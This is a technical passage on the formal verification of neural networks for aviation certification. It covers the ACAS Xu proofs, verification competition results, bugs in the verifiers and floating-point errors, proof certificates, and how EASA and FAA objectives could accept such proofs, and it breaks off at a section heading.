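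**Straight-line bounds.** A better method keeps the formulas in terms of x₁ and x₂. The h₁ unit is never negative before the ReLU, so h₁ is exactly 1 + x₁ − x₂. The h₂ unit can be on or off, so the verifier replaces it with a straight line that never falls below it. The line rises from 0, when x₁ + x₂ − 1 is −1, to 1, when x₁ + x₂ − 1 is 1, which gives h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2. Therefore

y ≤ 1 + x₁ − x₂ + (x₁ + x₂)/2 = 1 + 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂.

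This is largest at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where it equals 2.5. The bound has improved but is still above 2.2.

**One split.** The verifier now considers the two states of the h₂ unit separately:

- If the unit is off, h₂ = 0 and y = 1 + x₁ − x₂, which is at most 2.
- If the unit is on, y = (1 + x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 2x₁, which is also at most 2.

Every input belongs to one of these cases, so y never exceeds 2 and the network satisfies the limit. If the limit were 1.9, the second case would lead to a counterexample, because x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5 give y = 2.

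*Branch-and-bound* automates this procedure. The verifier calculates bounds, splits the problem if they are too loose, and repeats this for each part until it has proved every part safe or found a counterexample. It can split the range of an input instead of a unit, which suits networks with few inputs. The best current verifiers run these calculations on graphics processors. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, also adjusts the slopes of its lines to make the bounds as tight as possible.

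### The ACAS Xu experiment

For almost ten years, researchers have tested verifiers on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The system reports "clear of conflict" or advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its table of advice took up more than two gigabytes, which raised the same memory problem as the other ACAS X tables.

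Its designers therefore tried neural networks. The table had seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advice. The designers limited the time to nine values and trained a separate network for each combination of time and previous advice, 45 in all. Each network takes the other five inputs, has 300 ReLU units, and outputs a score for each of the five possible pieces of advice. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Together, the networks need less than three megabytes.

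Engineers had checked earlier versions of the system with 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations can't rule out a fault between the tested points. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote ten properties and checked them with Reluplex. In the table, the "intruder" is the other aircraft, and the times are totals for the checks that finished.

| | Property | Networks checked | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
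| 1 | For a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| 2 | In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 | For an intruder straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 8 hours |
| 4 | The same applies if the intruder is straight ahead and moving away more slowly | 42 | Proved | 3 hours |
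| 5 | For a near intruder approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6 | For an intruder far enough away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7 | With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8 | With a large vertical separation and previous advice of "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |
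| 9 | For a nearby intruder, the advice is "strong left" even if it was previously "weak right" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10 | For a faraway intruder, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 6 hours |

Reluplex proved the property in 130 of the 171 combinations of property and network, refuted it in 36 and timed out on five. The checks that finished took about ten days of computing in total. On eight simpler properties, Reluplex solved all eight in under two minutes each, while the best of the five general-purpose solvers that Katz and colleagues tried solved only three within four hours each.

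The refutations of property 2 revealed a problem with the property. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, and the researchers later decided that this was acceptable. The counterexample to property 8 was a real disagreement between a network and the original table, and the researchers expected to correct it by retraining the network.

The value of a proof also depends on the numbers in the property. Property 3 covers intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost exactly head-on, with the two aircraft flying at a minimum of 980 and 960 feet per second. At those speeds they would meet in less than a second. The proof rules out an absurd answer just before a collision, but it does not show that the networks warn early enough to prevent one.

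### Local robustness and input-output properties

The ten ACAS Xu properties are *input-output safety properties*. Each specifies which outputs are acceptable for a region of inputs. Someone has to define the region and the acceptable outputs, which is easiest when each input has a physical meaning, such as a distance or speed.

*Local robustness* requires less knowledge of the right answer. It means that small changes around one given input x do not change the output by more than a stated tolerance. For ACAS Xu, Katz and colleagues required the advice to stay the same for every x′ that satisfies

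‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ,

which allows each input to change by up to δ. They checked five points with five values of δ. At one point, Reluplex found a change of advice for δ = 0.05 but proved that none existed for δ = 0.025. At another, it proved robustness for δ = 0.1, which took four hours, compared with six seconds for δ = 0.01.

A network that gives the same wrong advice at x and everywhere nearby is still locally robust at x. Proving local robustness at a thousand points covers only the neighbourhoods of those points. Katz and colleagues defined a *global* version that compares two copies of the network across all inputs, but in 2017 they could prove it only for small networks.

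### Closed-loop safety

Input-output properties and local robustness both concern a single answer from the network. In flight, each piece of advice changes the aircraft's path, which changes the network's next input. *Closed-loop* verification covers the network and the aircraft together:

sₜ₊₁ = g(sₜ, f(sₜ)).

Here sₜ is the state at step t (including positions and speeds), f(sₜ) is the network's advice, and g describes how the aircraft moves. The claim is that no permitted starting state ever leads to a collision.

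This is harder to prove because over-approximations compound. If each one-second step made the estimated range of positions 5% wider than it should be, after a minute the range would be about 19 times (1.05⁶⁰) as wide as it should be, and almost any manoeuvre would appear to risk a collision.

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) describes a way around this. Its method rounds the network's inputs to a grid, as a safety net does, and then works backwards from collisions to find the situations that could lead to them. The researchers set out to prove the ACAS Xu prototype safe, but found many cases in which the original networks, without rounding, led to near mid-air collisions, even with perfect sensors and ideal manoeuvres. Some of these cases involved more extreme speeds than random simulations had revealed. The networks could fail at their main task even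 though all but a few of the input-output checks on them had either succeeded or found behaviour that the researchers accepted.

For some systems, developers can replace a long simulation with a proof about one step. They train a second network, called a *safety certificate*, to mark out a set of states. The verifier must then prove that every state in the set is safe and that one step from any of them leads to a state in the set. If so, a system that starts in the set never leaves it. One test set in the 2026 competition contains 12 problems of this kind, and three tools settled all of them, proving six and refuting six. These systems had only two to six state variables, and the proofs assume that the model of how the system moves is accurate.

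### How large a network can verifiers handle now?

Researchers compare verifiers each year at VNN-COMP, where the organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 test sets in the main track. In 2026 the main track had 13 tools and 24 test sets with 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

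Three tools, including the winner, settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, took less than three seconds for each of the first 45 proofs. Reluplex had averaged more than two and a half hours per proof for property 1.

The table shows some of the winner's other results, as Ladner and colleagues report them.

| Test set | Parameters in each network | Problems | Settled by the winner |
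|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 100% |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

The component-life networks are the closest of these to a product an avionics company might certify. Collins Aerospace proposed them as a realistic example for future aircraft systems. The networks use sensor readings taken over time to estimate how long a part such as a bearing or pump will last. Some of the properties require the estimate to stay in an expected range for given input ranges. Others concern small disturbances, or require the estimate to move in a consistent direction as readings rise or fall. Seven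 tools settled every problem, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, because the size of X and the type of calculation can matter more. VGGNet16 is about 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, but some of its problems allow only one pixel of the image to change, which leaves most units in a known state. Transformers combine their values in ways that are not piecewise linear, so straight-line bounds fit them less well.

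The percentages also depend on how the organisers chose the problems. The designers of the CIFAR-100 and transformer sets removed problems that a basic method could solve, so their results understate success on typical cases. Most problems have time limits of a few minutes or less, whereas a developer certifying an aircraft could run a verifier for weeks.

Some problems remain hard even with more time. One test set uses image classifiers trained specifically to be easy to verify. When researchers ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of these networks for up to 1,000 seconds each, it timed out on 5%. The competition used 60 of the properties, including many of the slowest, and the winner settled 63% of them. In the traffic sign set, the tools found counterexamples but proved no properties.

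### Can a verifier be wrong?

A counterexample is easy to check, but a developer usually has to trust the verifier when it reports a proof. Verifiers are complicated programs, and they have bugs. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests for these bugs with 26 networks trained to give wrong answers at 206 hidden points and correct, stable answers almost everywhere else, so that an ordinary search would miss the errors. A verifier that reports a proof of safety around one of these points must be wrong. The test exposed bugs in three leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN.

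VNN-COMP awards ten points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. In the 2026 main track, α,β-CROWN had one incorrect result, while NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, had 94. Vibecheck, which finished second, had none, although its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code.

However, tools are penalized only for errors that someone can demonstrate. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, while the winner proved 123. That set excluded properties with known counterexamples, so a faulty tool that answered "proved" every time would also have scored 100%. Some tools don't aim for certainty. SobolBox, for example, samples many inputs and searches for the worst outputs, and its developer describes its positive answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

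Rounding is a more basic problem. Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer that runs the network rounds after each step. In standard single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 because the format can't represent 2²⁴ + 1, while double precision gives the correct answer, 1. The result can also depend on the order of operations, which may differ between processors.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can invalidate a proof. They adjusted the brightness of an image until a complete verifier could only just prove that small changes would not affect the network's answer. Among those small changes, they found images that the running network classified differently. Szász and colleagues designed networks with hidden behaviour that depends on the precision or order of the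 calculations. Such a network is safe when computed exactly but can behave completely differently on a particular computer. Every verifier they tested failed to detect this.

An aircraft developer is unlikely to sabotage its own network, so ordinary rounding near a limit is the more realistic concern. A margin between the proven bound and the limit helps. In the worked example, the verifier proved y ≤ 2 and the limit was 2.2, so the installed program would still be safe if its output differed from the exact network's by at most 0.2. The developer would have to prove separately that the difference stays that small. Integer or fixed-point arithmetic can make this easier because it avoids floating-point effects or keeps the rounding error within a known bound.

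### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can produce a *proof certificate*, a record that a much simpler program can check, which reduces the need to trust the verifier. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that proving a fast, complex verifier has no errors is usually impractical, but proving this for a small checker is feasible.

The worked example has a short certificate. It records the split on the h₂ unit and, for each case, how to combine the input limits to rule out an output above 2.2:

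- **Unit off, y = 1 + x₁ − x₂:** add x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 0. The result is x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1, so y ≤ 2.
- **Unit on, y = 2x₁:** multiply x₁ ≤ 1 by 2. The result is 2x₁ ≤ 2, so y ≤ 2.

It also needs a line showing that the h₁ unit is always on, because 1 + x₁ − x₂ is at least 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The checker only has to multiply, add and compare. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution. The verifier Marabou uses a version of this lemma to produce its certificates, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024).

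*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) reports an early trial on 113 properties that Marabou had proved. Some of the proof certificates contained errors, probably because of rounding, although Marabou's final answers were correct. Marabou's built-in checker also uses rounded arithmetic, so it does not remove this doubt. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a separate checker, written in a language that let its developers prove the checker correct.

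Certificates can become very large because they need an entry for every split. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of units. Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits to prove property 1 for 41 networks, an average of 37,000 per network.

*PICID* (2025) reports that the Imandra program, the only formally verified checker known to PICID's developers, works only for small networks because it lacks basic optimisations. The PICID verifier instead writes its certificates in a standard format that existing checkers can read. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory certificates as a long-term goal for VNN-COMP, but the 2026 competition did not require them. A certificate applies only to the network the verifier analysed. If that was the exact mathematical version, the developer still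 has to account for rounding on the aircraft's computer.

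## How can a proof count towards a regulator's objective?

A proof about a neural network counts as compliance evidence only if a regulator accepts that it satisfies all or part of a certification objective. Regulators already accept proofs about conventional software under DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C. In non-binding guidance, EASA has described formal methods as promising for neural networks. It has also tried them with Collins Aerospace on a network that estimates how long bearings will last.

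### The precedent in conventional software

Under DO-333, a developer can use formal analysis in place of some reviews and tests. For example, a proof about the stall-warning program could replace tests at individual angles. The developer must write the property and the design in notations with a mathematically defined meaning, show that the method is sound, and state and justify every assumption, such as the range of values the angle sensor can send.

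Developers also use tests to measure structural coverage, so they lose that measurement if they replace the tests with proofs. DO-333 therefore requires them to show instead that the analysis covers each requirement completely, that the requirements together define an output for all input conditions, and that the program has no unintended data flows or surplus code. Some tests on the aircraft's own computer are still required, because a proof about a program usually assumes that the hardware behaves as expected.

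A companion standard, DO-330, covers trust in the tools. A developer who relies on a tool's output without checking it must *qualify* the tool, which means showing that it is dependable enough for its job. The five qualification levels run from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. A program that generates level A code needs TQL-1, because a bug in it could put an error into the aircraft. A tool that only looks for errors usually needs TQL-5, but it needs TQL-4 if the software is at level A or B and the developer uses the tool's results to skip other work.

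### Which conditions can a neural network meet?

The condition on notation is easy to meet for a trained network, which is already a mathematical formula, and for properties about distances, speeds or temperatures. Soundness takes more work, because the developer has to allow for rounding on the aircraft's computer, and most verifiers ignore this rounding. The assumptions would include the limits of the operational design domain and how other software prepares the network's inputs.

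The hardest condition is that the requirements define an output for every input. For the stall-warning network, two requirements could meet it, that the network warn above 15 degrees and that it stay silent otherwise. An engineer who tried to prove both would find the fault at 25 degrees. Few networks have a specification this complete. Developers usually list properties that good answers should have, and many networks, including bad ones, can satisfy the list. Christensen and colleagues point out that researchers have proved selected properties of networks but have not used formal methods to show that a network fully agrees with a complete table of correct answers. Proofs of selected properties can replace tests of those properties, but not structural coverage as evidence that nothing unintended remains.

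Cofer argued in 2023 that simple networks, which have a few numerical inputs with known limits, could qualify for any assurance level, even A. The developer would have to follow a full learning assurance process and justify the absence of unintended behaviour through formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense test data. Companies often use these networks in place of an existing conventional algorithm to save memory or computing time, so engineers can specify the right answer for every input. EASA's initial exclusion of levels A and B also covers simple networks, although the argument for exempting them is fairly strong.

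### The ForMuLA bearing estimator

ForMuLA ("Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance") was a research project that EASA and Collins completed in April 2023. According to EASA's summary of the results, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the test case was a deep network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so a wrong estimate is less urgent than an error in flight. The team examined stability, robustness and intended behaviour properties.

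In EASA's usage, stability concerns ordinary fluctuations such as sensor noise, and robustness concerns adverse conditions. A developer can express both in the same way. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, shows how to reduce a stability check to the sign of one number. The developer takes a recorded input X, a set Ω of inputs within 5% of it, and lower and upper limits l(X) and u(X) on the output. The property holds if

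max(f(Z) − u(X), l(X) − f(Z)) ≤ 0 for every Z in Ω.

In a hypothetical example, the network predicts 100 hours for X, and the limits are 90 and 110 hours. If its outputs across Ω range from 93 to 108 hours, the first difference is at most −2 and the second at most −3, so the property holds with a margin of two hours. If some input in Ω produces 112 hours, the first difference is +2 and that input is a counterexample.

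Engineers need some knowledge of bearings to write the intended behaviour. The network's inputs include *condition indicators*, numbers that track a bearing's health over a window of time. If an indicator of damage climbs faster, the estimated life should not rise. One way to write this is to take a recorded window x, add a steadily growing amount to one indicator,

x′ₜ = xₜ + s·t, for every slope s from 0 to a chosen maximum,

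and require f(x′) ≤ f(x). The verifier then checks every slope in the range, where a tester could try only some of them.

In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) wrote stability and monotonicity requirements for a bearing-life network as linear constraints that an existing verifier could handle. To save time, they developed a two-step method that uses abstract interpretation, a form of bound propagation, to prove properties quickly, and simulation to search for counterexamples. When the bounds are too loose to prove a property, simulation may still refute it, but finding no counterexample doesn't prove it. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) also combined several methods in a pipeline to check the local stability of a network for aircraft maintenance.

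EASA and Collins concluded that formal methods can help to show stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools would have to handle larger networks. The 2026 verification competition showed that size has since become less of a problem for the component-life networks that Collins had proposed. The tools refuted about a quarter of the properties specified for those networks, so some of a developer's requirements will probably fail on the first attempt, even if they look reasonable.

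### From single test points to the whole operating domain

Kirov and colleagues wanted the network to be stable everywhere, but they proved stability only around the points in their test dataset. They left calculating how much this approximation could miss to future work. This gap matters for certification because, in objective LM-12, EASA asks for evidence of the trained model's stability across the constituent's whole operational design domain.

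Whether a developer can close this gap depends largely on the number of inputs. If each input runs from 0 to 1 and each proof covers a box 0.05 wide, a network with five inputs has 20⁵, or 3.2 million, boxes. Proofs around 1,000 test points would cover at most 0.03% of the domain. At one second per proof, one computer could check every box in 37 days, and 40 computers could do it in a day. With 100 inputs there would be about 10¹³⁰ boxes, too many for any computer to check one by one.

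Most of those boxes would contain readings that no real bearing produces, so a developer might reasonably concentrate the proofs on recorded data. The proofs then cover only a sample of the possible inputs. If a property holds around all of 1,000 independently chosen test points, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that it holds around at least 99.7% of the points that the same source would produce. This is better evidence than 1,000 ordinary tests, because each proof covers a whole neighbourhood. But the claim again depends on whether the test data represent the conditions in service.

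Collins has also worked on a proof-based way to meet the generalisation objective, LM-04. In *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, Clavière presents a way to bound the generalisation error with a mathematical guarantee instead of a statistical confidence level. A simple example shows how such a bound is possible, though the Collins method may work differently.

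A network with one input imitates a slower program. Engineers compare the two at inputs 0.1 apart and find errors of at most 0.5. A verifier proves that the network's output changes by no more than 3 per unit of input, and the engineers know that the program's output changes by no more than 2. No input is more than 0.05 from a tested one, so the error anywhere is at most

0.5 + (3 + 2) × 0.05 = 0.75.

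This bound holds for every input in the range, however often each one occurs in service, so it avoids the main weakness of the statistical bounds. However, the developer must know how fast the correct answer can change. An existing algorithm can provide that figure, but the figure is much harder to justify when the answer is the life of a bearing, because a crack can suddenly spread.

### What did MLEAP and the FAA's research find?

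ForMuLA contributed to a larger study for EASA by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and Numalis, which sells a formal verification tool for neural networks. EASA's *MLEAP* final report (2024) covers three test cases: a speech recogniser for air traffic control, a detector of damage on aircraft, and networks for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system.

The team found that theoretical generalisation bounds can be precise for networks of moderate size but are inconclusive for deep ones. A developer of a large network therefore can't rely on these bounds alone to satisfy LM-04. The team recommends adding statistical tests, simulations and an analysis of the errors. It also warns that a score such as 95% accuracy means little until someone has examined how the other 5% of cases are distributed. If they all involve the same kind of damage, inspectors could miss that damage every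 time.

The results on data were less encouraging. The team identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative, and reviewed more than 80 references. None of the methods it tested could isolate even some of these factors, and all of them needed expert interpretation. The basic difficulty is that measuring a dataset's coverage requires already knowing everything it should cover. Formal methods don't help with this, because a verifier analyses only the network and input region it is given.

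The team had more success with robustness and stability, where its experiments confirmed and extended ForMuLA's findings. The team rates formal methods as suitable for checking the stability of both the trained model and the installed version, but not for measuring bias or showing that the training algorithm is stable. Most proofs were still limited to the neighbourhood of particular inputs, so the team recommends combining them with statistical methods to cover more of the domain. The advice is sensible, although Numalis had a commercial interest in a favourable view of formal methods.

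The FAA's June 2026 report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, evaluates current verification and validation methods and concludes that assurance frameworks need significant advances. It calls for better ways to manage the uncertainty in learned models and for more research on human–AI interaction and real-time monitoring. A proof about a frozen network contributes little to either research area. The research behind the report ended in September 2024, so it does not cover later improvements in verifiers.

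NASA (2024) includes formal methods in a collection of evidence for learned components in aircraft. It does not specify how much evidence is enough at each level of criticality, so a developer still can't work out how many proofs to produce.

### Matching proofs to EASA's objectives

The table applies these findings to objectives in EASA's Issue 02. Objectives whose numbers begin with IMP concern the installed version of the model.

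| Objective | What a proof can settle | What it can support | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting requirements (LM-10) | Whether a precisely written property holds throughout a stated region | The claim that the model has no unintended behaviour | Whether the property is the right one, and whether anyone forgot one |
| Stability (LM-12, IMP-09) | Stability near a given input, or everywhere if there are few inputs | Stability across a larger domain, together with representative test points | Whether the assumed noise matches the real sensors |
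| Robustness (LM-13, IMP-10) | The effect of disturbances that a formula can describe | The search for inputs that cause errors | The effect of conditions that are hard to describe exactly, such as fog |
| Generalisation (LM-04, LM-14) | The largest possible error between test points, if the correct answer changes at a known maximum rate | Statistical estimates of the error rate | How often errors will occur in service |
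| Stability of the training algorithm (LM-11) | Nothing practical at present | – | Comparisons of repeated training runs |
| Preserving the model's properties during conversion (IMP-06) | Whether the trained and installed versions agree within a tolerance | The reuse of earlier proofs and tests | Whether the hardware behaves as the proof assumes |
| Completeness of the checks (LM-16) | Whether the proofs leave any part of a defined domain unchecked | The choice of further tests | Whether the domain includes every relevant condition |
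| Suitable data (DM-08) | Nothing about the real world | The search for examples that contradict a known rule | Whether the data represent conditions in service |

For LM-16, EASA suggests that developers measure performance for all pairs of operating conditions, but for stability it asks for coverage of the whole domain. Ten conditions with ten ranges each make 45 pairs and 4,500 combinations, compared with 10¹⁰ combinations of all ten conditions. Proofs could therefore be most useful for stability, where EASA asks for the most coverage, but only for networks with few enough inputs.

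Conversion is probably the most natural place to start. The developer doesn't need to know the right answer for any input, because the trained network f serves as the reference for the installed network g. The verifier treats the two as one larger network and tries to prove that

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε

for every x in the domain, where ε is the agreed tolerance. A bearing-life developer might accept a difference of half an hour.

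Developers could also prove a property for many similar networks at once. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents a verification tool that can analyse a network while its weights vary within set limits. If a developer stores weights between −1 and 1 in eight bits, rounding changes each weight by at most 0.004. A proof for all weights within 0.004 of the trained values would therefore cover the rounded network. The developer would still have to allow for rounding during the network's calculations.

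### Has any regulator accepted proofs as a means of compliance?

EASA's clearest published wording on formal methods is in Issue 02. For robustness (LM-13), EASA calls them "a promising MOC" (means of compliance) but adds that they "appear to be limited to local evaluations". It suggests using them to find inputs that cause errors, which the developer can add to the training data. For conversion (IMP-06), it says more firmly that specific verification methods, such as formal methods, are "expected to be necessary".

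In its announcement of ForMuLA, EASA described some formal methods as "efficient means of compliance" for objectives in its concept paper. But according to the project's summary, the report does not recommend particular methods or tools. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe formal methods for neural networks as "being explored". In 2026, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* still found no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives.

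The newer drafts have not clearly changed this position. EASA's summary of NPA 2025-07 and its announcement of Proposed Issue 03 describe the scope of the guidance without mentioning formal methods. Cofer's 2023 outline of the draft industry standard lists generalisation, stability and robustness as properties that developers must show, but names no method for showing them. MLEAP's results may influence the final texts, since EASA said it would use them in its AI rulemaking and its work with EUROCAE.

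The FAA recognises DO-333 for conventional software, and a stability proof would be relevant evidence for sensitivity, one of the FAA's six characteristics of a trained model. In either jurisdiction, the applicant would need to agree with the regulator in advance on what the proof may replace. The applicant's plan could follow DO-333 and state the property to be proved, the region of inputs covered, the arithmetic, the assumptions and the tool. The regulator could then record in an issue paper or certification review item which objective the proof satisfies and which tests the applicant may omit.

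### Renewing proofs when a model changes

A proof applies to one set of weights, so retraining a network invalidates all of its proofs. But the properties usually stay the same, and a computer can check them again. If a developer has 1,000 proofs that take a minute each, one machine can repeat them in about 17 hours.

The developer also has to update the assurance case that cites the proofs. Engineers often run the verifier separately and add a reference to the result. If they change the system and forget to repeat the proof, the assurance case still looks complete, but its evidence is about an old version.

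Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, automate most of this work:

1. An engineer writes each requirement in a restricted form of English, using templates.
2. A program translates the requirement into a formal property.
3. A suitable verification tool checks the property against a model of the control software.
4. Another program adds the result to the assurance case as evidence for the relevant claim.

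The system can repeat the last two steps without help if the software changes, but an engineer has to rewrite the requirements if they change. The case studies include a robot that removes screws and adapts to new types, and a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to a robot that inspects a nuclear storage facility. The robot slows down when radiation passes one threshold, and stops to await recovery when radiation passes a second. One tool checks the control logic, and another, PRISM, calculates the probabilities of different outcomes. When a PRISM property or result changes, software rebuilds the corresponding part of the safety argument, but engineers still have to link the results about the control logic by hand.

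The team also plans for the software to reopen claims while the robot is in service. It would mark a claim for review if a monitor detected that an assumption was false, or if confidence in the claim fell below a threshold such as 95%. So far the team has built only the part that works during design.

Both projects verify models of control software, not neural networks, but a developer could connect a neural network verifier in the same way. After retraining, the software would repeat every proof, withdraw any claim whose property no longer held, and show engineers the counterexamples. It should also withdraw a claim when the verifier runs out of time, because an old proof provides no evidence about the new weights. Engineers would still need to decide whether the properties remained suitable, for example if the airline had started flying to colder airports.

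### Can a regulator trust the tool and the specification?

The strongest objection to giving credit for proofs is that a mistake in either the verifier or the property can make a proof worthless, and both mistakes are realistic. Leading verifiers have had bugs that produced false proofs. DO-330 treats verification tools more lightly on the assumption that other activities might catch the errors they miss, but there may be no other activities if a developer replaces the tests with a proof.

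Researchers have started to verify the verification tools themselves. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) covers one component of VeRAPAk, a neural network verifier. The component divides a region into parts, and if it left a gap between them, the verifier could miss a counterexample there. Even with this component proved correct, users must still trust the rest of the tool.

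Proof certificates are a more practical solution, because the developer would only have to qualify the small program that checks them and could then change verifiers every year without qualifying each new one. For now, formally verified checkers handle only small networks, so a cautious regulator could accept proofs in addition to tests, or require two independently developed verifiers to agree.

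Regulators should also check whether a tool has produced a proof or a probabilistic answer. NNV3 has a mode that gives probabilistic answers to problems that are too hard to prove. These can be useful evidence, but they should count as statistics, not as proofs under DO-333.

Better tools cannot correct a poor specification. A network that estimated 1,000 hours for every bearing would satisfy all three kinds of property in the bearing example, because its estimate would be stable and robust and would never rise when damage increased. The network would still be useless, as a simple accuracy test would show, so proofs of this kind need to accompany performance tests. A developer of conventional software also has to show separately that its requirements are right, but those requirements normally define what the program should do for every input. For most networks, the provable properties describe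 only part of the intended behaviour.

Developers can reduce the risk of overlooking a property by using a tool to identify what the network does. *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance* describes Prophecy, a NASA tool that examines a network and proposes *contracts* of the form "if the input meets this condition, the output has this property". A verifier then tries to prove each one. For the faulty stall-warning network, it could prove one contract stating that the network warns at every angle from 15.1 to 24.9 degrees, and another stating that it gives no warning from 25 to 40 degrees. An engineer who read the second contract would recognise a dangerous fault that nobody had thought to test for.

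## Can camera-based systems be formally verified?

To verify a network, a developer has to define a set of inputs and the outputs that are safe for it. For a camera-based landing system, the safe outputs can be defined, for example as position estimates within five metres of the true position, but nobody can write down which sets of pixel values show a runway. Researchers therefore replace the camera with something they can describe mathematically, and how well each proof applies to the real system depends on how accurately the replacement represents the camera.

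### Why can't a developer specify the images?

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have five inputs, and nearly any combination of distance, angles and speeds within the limits describes a possible encounter. A greyscale image of 128 by 128 pixels has 16,384 inputs, each between 0 and 255, and almost every combination looks like static, for which there is no right answer. For verification, the developer needs to define the tiny fraction of images that a camera could record on a real approach, and the aircraft's true position for each. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), there is no established method for modelling that range of images mathematically. A program that could identify these images exactly would already do most of what the network is meant to do.

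Developers therefore tend to rely on tests instead. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) notes that assuring a neural network often means only measuring its accuracy on images not used in training, although DO-178C treats testing as just one part of verification.

### Why robustness to small pixel changes is not enough

Local robustness avoids the specification problem by starting from a real photograph. A verifier might prove that the position estimate barely changes when each pixel's brightness shifts by up to 3 of the 255 levels. This is useful evidence about sensor noise, but the dangers during an approach involve much larger changes to the image.

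Fog is an example. A simple model mixes each pixel with a uniform haze:

new pixel = (1 − t) × old pixel + t × 200,

where t is the share of haze. With t = 0.3, a dark pixel of 20 becomes 74. It has changed by 54 levels, 18 times as much as the proof allows. Glare can turn a whole region white, and an unfamiliar airport changes almost every pixel. Even a slight sideways movement of the aircraft can turn a pixel at the runway's edge from dark tarmac to white paint. Meanwhile, most of the changes that the proof does cover are patterns of noise that no camera would produce.

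Developers can instead verify *semantic* changes, described by a few meaningful numbers. In the fog formula, all 16,384 pixels depend on t alone, so the verifier only has to check a line through the space of images, from t = 0 to t = 0.3. Brightness works the same way. Other researchers have checked a face classifier along lines in the input space of an image generator to see whether turning the head changes the classification.

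Such a proof covers every amount of haze, but only for one photograph and one formula for simulating haze. The formula ignores distance, although real fog hides the far end of a runway more than the near end. A developer could add distance to the formula, but would still need measurements to show that the result resembles real fog.

Many landing networks locate *keypoints*, such as the runway's corners, and conventional software uses them to calculate the aircraft's *pose* (its position and orientation). *LARD 2.0* (2026), a paper on datasets for landing systems, describes earlier work that used formal verification to give robustness guarantees for keypoint networks. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) deals with joint specifications, which limit the errors of several keypoints together.

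Setting a separate error limit for each runway corner does not distinguish errors that barely affect the calculated distance from errors that change it substantially. Suppose a runway appears 30 pixels wide and each corner can be wrong by two pixels. If all four corners move two pixels right, the runway keeps its shape and the calculated distance hardly changes. If the left corners move two pixels left and the right corners move two pixels right, the runway appears 34 pixels wide and the aircraft seems 12% closer than it is.

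### The FAA and Daedalean flight tests

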